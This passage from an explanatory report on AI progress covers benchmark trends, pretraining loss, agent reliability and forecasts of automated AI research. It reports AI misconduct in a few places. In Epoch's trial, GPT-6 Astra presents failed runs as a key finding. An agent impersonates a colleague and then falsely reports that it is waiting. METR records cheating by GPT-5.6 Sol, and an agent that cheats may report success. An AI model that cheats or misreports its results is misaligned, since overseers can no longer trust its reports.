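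Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated: the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score from several math benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described all three best. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, a skill they learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. With these models, scores jumped once and then grew two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

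The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. But it also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

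The three measures that sped up are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both, and reinforcement learning works well on verifiable tasks. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. This warning matters more to the developers' dates than the exact slope does, and it applies more to AGI than to OpenAI's automated researcher.

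In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asked whether Claude Mythos had broken the index's post-2024 trend, though Epoch AI had not yet given the model an official score. By December, the index did not seem to have sped up again, at least for the industry as a whole. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR was trying to explain why the index had stayed on trend when another measure, discussed below, had not. The trend of 15.5 points a year, starting from GPT-5's score of 150, gives a score of about 170 at the end of 2026.

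The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster to begin with, it then caught up and took the lead. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. The data for individual companies are sparse, but this reading would explain why the frontier has not sped up twice. It would also mean that Anthropic's recent surge is weak evidence that AI is improving AI in an ever faster loop.

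### Open problems as a test without a ceiling

In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Such problems have no score ceiling like GPQA's, and no model can have memorized the answers.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a perfectly smooth outside force can make the fluid's speed become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is roughly a century of nonstop work for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, less of the idea was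 the agents' own, but this would not affect whether the proof is correct.

A month later OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Many optimization problems, such as dividing a network to cut as many links as possible, seem too hard to solve exactly, so programmers use fast methods that get within a known distance of the best answer. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard method is as hard as solving a notoriously difficult class of problems exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, which suggests that it does more than recombine known techniques.

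Thirteen months before the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-5 led Epoch AI's FrontierMath list by solving a quarter of the problems, all of which had known answers. No benchmark could have fully measured the progress from that result to the proof.

The proofs show that AI can now surpass the best specialists at some of the hardest verifiable tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that it can do many other kinds of work. Both questions were precisely stated more than twenty years ago, and a proof checker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. These are ideal conditions for thousands of agents to try ideas and discard the failures. An agent that has to decide which question is worth asking doesn't have these advantages. Published successes also don't show how often the agents fail. A benchmark score counts failures, but a list of solved problems omits those on which the agents spent 88 hours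 and found nothing.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign. The loss is the average of these numbers:

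loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options each time. If the probability rises to one third, the loss falls to 1.10 and the perplexity to 3.

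In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that this number is key to understanding AI progress. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since predictable text takes less space to store. He thinks most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. In November he published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

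*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

The multiple is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research.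 If a company releases two years of progress in six months, its curve falls at four times the underlying rate for those six months, even if its researchers haven't sped up. Catching up would explain a good part of the kink without AI having sped up the research, and in that case the steep stretch should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Measurement may account for some of the rest, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and admits that the sample of code is small.

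The loss and the Epoch index also show progress speeding up at different times. The index began to climb faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall sharply in 2026, the index stayed on its trend. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two or three months, so a sevenfold acceleration in general capability should have been obvious by December.

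Reinforcement learning explains the first mismatch. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The second mismatch is more puzzling. Techkoll reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then be a much better predictor than its predecessors but gain less from longer reasoning, which would hold down its benchmark scores. METR vetted the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

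*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models is not reflected in the loss. Among models with equally good pretraining, index scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, tracking only the loss would miss roughly half of recent progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading closed models.

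Pachocki also wants perplexity to help define the limits that OpenAI has asked developers to agree on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, that it is easy to game, and that capping it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

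*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A developer could build a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would comply with any cap. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. This objection has little bearing on METR's sevenfold figure, because OpenAI had no cap to evade when it trained those 13 models. Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning does apply to the figure, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean a sevenfold faster approach to AGI.

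### What "twice as fast" depends on

Even a perfect record of scores would leave the difficulty that also affects time horizons: capability has no natural unit. Suppose that a company releases a model every year, that each model halves the previous one's chance of going wrong in an hour of work, and that errors strike at random:

| Year | Chance of failure per hour | One-hour tasks completed | Halvings so far | Task length at 50% success |
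|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 0 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 4% | 96% | 1 | 17 hours |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 2 | 34 hours |
| 4 | 1% | 99% | 3 | 69 hours |

The columns describe the same models but show different trends. The share of one-hour tasks completed rises by four points, then two, then one, so progress is slowing by that measure. The error rate halves each time, which is steady progress, and the length of the tasks the models can complete grows exponentially.

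Fogelson, Brown and colleagues argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that the right metric depends on what the user needs. They imagine two software engineers who use the same models. One has to check an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so her benefit stops growing once the success rate reaches 100%. She will soon stop noticing new models. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects, which has no such limit, so he will continue to notice improvements.

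The Epoch index gets its unit from the assumption that benchmark scores rise with capability along a logistic curve. On any one benchmark, that curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as about the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The doubling of the index's slope in 2024 could therefore partly reflect a scale that exaggerates the gaps between the more capable models.

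Stretching or squeezing the scale on which models are scored doesn't change their order or the date on which one of them first passed a given level. Developers' AGI dates don't depend on the scale either, since a system either passes an agreed test by the date or it doesn't. The scale does matter when someone extends a line on a chart to predict that date, though accurate forecasts give some reason to trust it. Epoch AI's pair of lines, for example, forecast well on data it had held back.

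The timing of the speed-ups is also hard to explain by a distorted scale. If each point above a certain score represented a smaller improvement, every company's curve should steepen as it passes that score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already at 130 in mid-2024, close to OpenAI's best models, yet by nostalgebraist's account Anthropic's curve did not steepen until late 2025, at a much higher score. Something about the companies' models must have changed, even if the scale is also distorted.

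This argument can't rule out that the newer benchmarks mostly reward long chains of reasoning. If they do, each company's score would jump when it learned to train reasoning models, even if its models improved much less at everything else. The straight line on WeirdML is consistent with this, but one benchmark with a short history can't confirm it. A better check would need tests outside programming and mathematics that can separate the models of 2023 from those of 2026. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range.

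## Reliability and success on real work

A hard benchmark can show that a model is able to solve certain problems, but anyone who wants to hand work to an agent also needs to know how often it will get that work right. Reliability is how consistently an AI succeeds at tasks of a given kind, and it can lag far behind ability. If an agent can rebuild a large program in a day but succeeds only half the time, its user still has to check every result, which for some programs takes nearly as long as writing them.

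### How far the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with noticing in 2025 that a simple model explained METR's first results well. Ord assumed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. As in METR's horizons, the minutes measure how long the task would take a skilled person.

Call the risk per minute λ, and divide a task of t minutes into n equal pieces. The agent gets through one piece with probability 1 − λt/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches:

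S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here S(t) is the chance of finishing the whole task. Setting it to one half gives a 50% horizon of ln 2 / λ, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. For any other success rate q, the horizon is ln(1/q) / λ, and dividing one horizon by the other removes λ:

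horizon at q ÷ horizon at 50% = ln(1/q) / ln 2

An agent's horizon at an 80% success rate is about 0.32 times its horizon at 50%, and its horizon at 99% is about 0.015 times its horizon at 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

The 99% horizon has to grow 69-fold, or about six doublings, to reach today's 50% horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would complete a given task 99% of the time about 22 months after they first completed it half the time.

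### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

Real agents have shorter 80% horizons than a constant failure rate would predict. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

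Results like these led Ord and others to a different view. Zhao quotes Ord's conclusion from 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as the task goes on. (The hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next minute for an agent that hasn't failed yet.) The usual way to describe a changing rate is a Weibull curve:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls. Zhao cites an analysis that put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people. The table compares two invented agents that both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

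| | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Falling rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Time until the 99% horizon reaches 12 hours, at 3.6 months per doubling | 22 months | 37 months |

When an agent's error rate falls during a task, it makes more of its mistakes near the start, so it is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to complete very long projects.

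Zhao's main point is that METR's curve can't show whether an agent's hourly risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 5% risk of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. The agent then completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 40% of five-hour tasks and 38% of six-hour tasks. The hourly risk is constant within each task, but someone who read these numbers as progress through a single task would conclude that it drops from 27% in the first hour to 7% in the sixth. The apparent drop occurs because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the long tasks it completes are nearly all easy ones.

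If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, METR's curve fits a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task equally well. Zhao proves this for a broad class of models in which tasks differ in difficulty.

Running the same task more than once helps distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant within each task, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour task once. Requiring four passes should then cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon fell by a factor of only about 2.4. On these assumptions, that smaller drop implies that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later view.

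Even this result holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested that in four experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps requested and scoring only the steps both versions shared. Accuracy on the shared steps fell every time, largely because the longer task came with longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real projects. Still, the finding means that nobody can yet tell from METR's data whether an agent is more likely to fail in its first hour or its tenth, and anyone forecasting reliability over weeks or months has to assume an answer.

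### Mistakes that agents don't correct

People also make mistakes throughout a long project, but they notice many of them in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents do this in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence that contradicted the mistake appeared before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

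One example shows how a small mistake can waste a whole run. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The early mistakes are weak evidence for a falling failure rate, because the sample contains only failed runs and a stuck agent lengthens its own run. Those 81 turns of waiting make the original mistake look earlier than it would have if the agent had stopped. Claude also annotated the runs, and they come from older systems, so current agents may catch more mistakes. Wang and colleagues still offer a useful practical finding, that resetting the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent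 would have followed again.

Cheating is a separate problem because an agent that cheats may report a success. METR found a record rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, but even a low rate adds up when a laboratory runs many agents. If each task carried an independent 4% risk of cheating (an invented figure), a batch of 25 tasks would have a 64% chance of containing at least one case. At a 1% risk, the chance would be 22%. A researcher who doesn't know which results are false has to check them all.

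### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

The best public data on reliability at real work come from a report that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. It estimates how often coding agents completed tasks that its own researchers had given them, with no human stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March | Success without help, October |
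|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gains are large for a seven-month period, and proportionally larger on the longer tasks. The success rate also falls slowly as tasks get longer. In October, the agent completed 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of tasks twice as long. If the failure rate per unit of length were constant and the same for every task, the second figure would have been about 21%. OpenAI's agents seem able to do some tasks at almost any length and others not at all, which fits METR's finding that repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail.

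Differences between types of work support the same conclusion. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the 25% result by calling it a stumble on "core software engineering" and, in its summary, by saying that the agents failed 75% of these tasks. The figure covers one kind of engineering, and it doesn't count a task as a success if the agent needed even one correction. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so counting tasks completed with help more than doubles the agents' success rate.

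OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the agents. The warning matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that researchers delegate two kinds of task, tidy and messy. Either of these invented histories would produce the published rise from 23% to 46%:

| | Agents improve and get messier work, March → October | Agents stay the same and get tidier work, March → October |
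|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that are tidy | 70% → 40% | 26% → 72% |
| Success on tidy tasks | 30% → 70% | 60% → 60% |
| Success on messy tasks | 5% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Success overall | 23% → 46% | 23% → 46% |

Better models probably explain more of the change than better choices about delegation, because other measures show that the models improved a great deal over the same months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) treats the two as joint explanations, which is fair. OpenAI could largely settle how much each contributed by giving its newest agents a fixed sample of the tasks from March.

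The outcomes are also estimates. In the September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If agents do worse on work that is hard to judge, leaving it out makes them look more reliable than they are. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the two reports aren't directly comparable.

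### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

OpenAI's claim to have met its September 2026 target depends heavily on how one reads its definition of an automated research intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged its own work against a goal and definition it had chosen. It also points out that the definition's qualifiers make the target much easier to meet, because the tasks are well defined, a person is steering, and the work takes days rather than months.

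OpenAI's success rates alone don't establish the claim. The rates in the table stop at eight-hour tasks, about one working day. Fitting METR's type of curve to October's two figures and extending it to a task of three working days gives a predicted success rate of about 17% without help. Few laboratories would keep a human intern with that rate, but an AI system that costs little and can run around the clock might still be worth having.

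However, the definition sets no success rate and requires only that the system can do the work under direction. Outside evidence supports OpenAI on that ability. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents at AI companies were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. By November, METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called Astra the research intern he had wanted.

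OpenAI has therefore probably met the target as it defined it. But it has not shown that the intern is reliable, and the intern is not an assistant one could leave alone for three days. The March 2028 target for an automated researcher could be ambiguous in the same way, because "can" might again mean anything from succeeding one time in six to succeeding nearly every time. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by stating now what success rate the researcher must reach, on what length of task and with how much help.

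### Work that needs judgment

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which tested six models on tasks that employees do regularly. The graders used the standards they apply to colleagues, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to an AI. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

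Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the models were two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone. The models may also have earned most of their points on the easier requirements. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

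One failure is especially relevant to automated research. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked whether the experiment had finished would have passed it, and someone had to ask why so many answers were missing to spot the problem.

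Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard in a later test, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch produces both the test and the index, so the result is a useful check on the index. It shows that a model can lead on a combination of dozens of benchmarks and still produce work that testers wouldn't accept.

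The trial may understate progress, though. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, AI will always fall short on the tasks that remain, and the number removed would be the better measure of progress. As of October, Epoch had removed one. In an earlier trial by Epoch's Anson Ho, in February, the models failed every task, but Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade.

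METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an *MIT Technology Review* report, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models did worse than people on the philosophy task.

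The "none" result was relayed through two news outlets, and the coverage doesn't include the number of designs or the standard for calling one useful. The result supports the conclusion that models were clearly weaker at this work than at coding, but not that they can never design a useful test. METR's June report had already found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment than at engineering. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, but said that much more work was needed.

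AI researchers have to design good tests and notice when an experiment has failed for a mundane reason. OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints about their agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. But they also credited the company's coding agent with helping to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the weakness is not absolute. Judgment tasks have no long record of scores, so forecasters can't tell how quickly the models are improving at them.

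### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that the gap between tests and real work is large enough to discredit the most popular charts of AI progress. Naam compares 80% horizons from two kinds of source. The in-house figures come from OpenAI's November report and from the model card, or technical description, of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark figures are estimates made by converting scores on the Epoch index into METR-style horizons. Naam also uses the horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly reaches superintelligence. Dividing the benchmark or scenario figure by the in-house one gives these ratios:

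| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| Epoch index, for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row starts from an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These sound absurdly short for agents that can work for days, but a rough check gives a similar answer. METR's type of curve, fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month and using the middle of each time band, implies these horizons:

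| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The check is crude, especially at 80%, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Still, it helps explain another of Naam's claims, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. In the rough figures, the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. Agents at OpenAI came to do much more of the difficult work without becoming much more dependable on the simple work.

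Critics have a point in objecting to Naam's choice of the Epoch index, which wasn't designed to produce horizons in hours, and the conversion extrapolates far beyond the lengths METR had measured. Their objection makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it. Naam's ratio of 33 for matching models is better to quote than 133, because it is much closer to the gap of just over twentyfold that METR's own measurements suggest. The gap is similar at 50%, where METR's figure of a working week is about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

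METR's tasks all have solutions, but some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, or to fix a fault in a system it can't access. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as OpenAI's in October, that alone would make the 80% horizon about eight times shorter. At a 50% success rate, the same share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by only about 40%, which would still leave a gap of roughly tenfold. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to have skilled people attempt a sample of the same tasks, because they would fail the impossible ones too.

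Changes in what researchers delegate can more easily distort the trend than explain the size of the gap at any one time. If researchers hand over messier work as agents improve, the in-house horizon will rise more slowly than the agents' ability, and Naam's widening gap will partly reflect growing trust. But companies need that messy work done, so an agent that does well only on the tasks METR chose is less useful to them than METR's chart suggests, even if the chart is accurate for those tasks.

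Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate the best agents. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This measures something different from OpenAI's figure, though the rise seems faster. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision, and the work can still need substantial correction. Claude itself gave some of the ratings.

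Outsiders can't tell from what Anthropic has released whether this reply is right. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's public models, at least, show no lead over OpenAI's, since Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same average score in Epoch's October trial. For a lead in internal agents to explain even a tenfold gap, Anthropic's would have to be more than three doublings ahead of OpenAI's, or about a year's progress at the latest doubling rate.

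## How GPT-5 and later releases moved the forecasts

Most people don't follow time horizons or success rates. They form a view of AI progress by trying a famous model when it comes out. Their reaction depends on what they expected, so a model can improve on its predecessors at the usual rate and still disappoint them by falling short of its advertising. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg (2025) quotes an AI researcher who made this distinction on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. The researcher thought the model would be better, but called it a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting".

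### GPT-5 against its promises and against the trend

OpenAI had encouraged high expectations for GPT-5. Altman promoted the model as being like talking to an expert with a PhD, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed*. Marcus writes in *GPT-5* that Altman also posted a still from a *Star Wars* film before the launch, and that the post drew almost six million views.

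Users soon posted examples of GPT-5's failures. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* describes a map of the United States with invented states such as "New Jefst" and "Krizona". People who relied on ChatGPT for emotional support found the new model cold. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 users signed a petition for GPT-4o's return within days. OpenAI brought an older model back. Newport thought GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

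The petition was about the model's manner and is weak evidence about its ability. The maps are evidence that GPT-5 was unreliable on easy tasks, but people shared them because they were funny, and nobody counted how often it got such a map right.

GPT-5's time horizon was almost exactly on trend. In METR's revised figures, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 1 minute in April 2025. METR's trend since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days, which implies a horizon of about 3 hours 40 minutes for a model released sixteen weeks after o3. GPT-5 reached 3 hours 34 minutes. Some of this agreement is expected because METR included GPT-5 when it fitted the trend, but GPT-5 was also close to the trend on the Epoch index. It scored 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in mid-2024, compared with the gain of about 17.5 that the trend implies.

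Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each far surpassed the model before, and people expected the same of GPT-5. It did far surpass GPT-4, with a horizon about sixty times as long, or 5.9 doublings. But o3 had already delivered 5.1 of those doublings, so regular users saw only the last 0.8 when GPT-5 came out. The same model would probably have astonished them if OpenAI had released nothing in between.

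Anthropic didn't change its dates in response to GPT-5. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who still expected at the end of August 2025 that powerful AI would be "buildable end of 2026".

### Why Greenblatt lengthened his timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, did change his forecast that month. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

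A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was overreacting to one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write up his views on the year so far.

Progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But he had thought an even bigger jump plausible, to a horizon of about eight hours by August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Without that jump, the route to full automation by 2029 looked too long to him:

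1. AI would first need an 80% horizon of one month. He gave this a 25% chance by the start of 2028, since it required a doubling every 96 days.
2. Going from there to automating all research engineering would probably take well over a year.
3. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to eighteen months.

Greenblatt's central forecast was too slow. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have taken GPT-5's revised figure to about 24 hours by November 2026. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. His doubt about the first step has held up better. If 80% horizons double every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's figure of a little over an hour, they will reach a month of work in spring 2028, just after his deadline.

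### *AI 2027* as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario of rapid progress. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and by the end of that year reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of the best people. 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later, but many readers took it for the date by which they thought this would probably happen. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2029.

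The authors later compared the scenario with events. For each numerical prediction, they worked out how fast reality had moved relative to the story. At 75% of the scenario's pace, something due 18 months after publication would take 24 months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. These are some of the results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
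|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |

The overall figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the project averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On coding horizons, actual progress matched the central path of the project's 2025 model but was only 66% as fast as a graph the project had published, which contained an error. The project disclosed the error, but it is still assessing its own predictions.

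AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. One exception was the top American company's lead, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the group now put at zero to two. By August it had added more misses. AI was less prominent than predicted in the public opinion survey it was tracking, and it saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort.

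Other forecasters had also missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a 2025 survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%. But they predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

### How the same forecasters shortened their timelines

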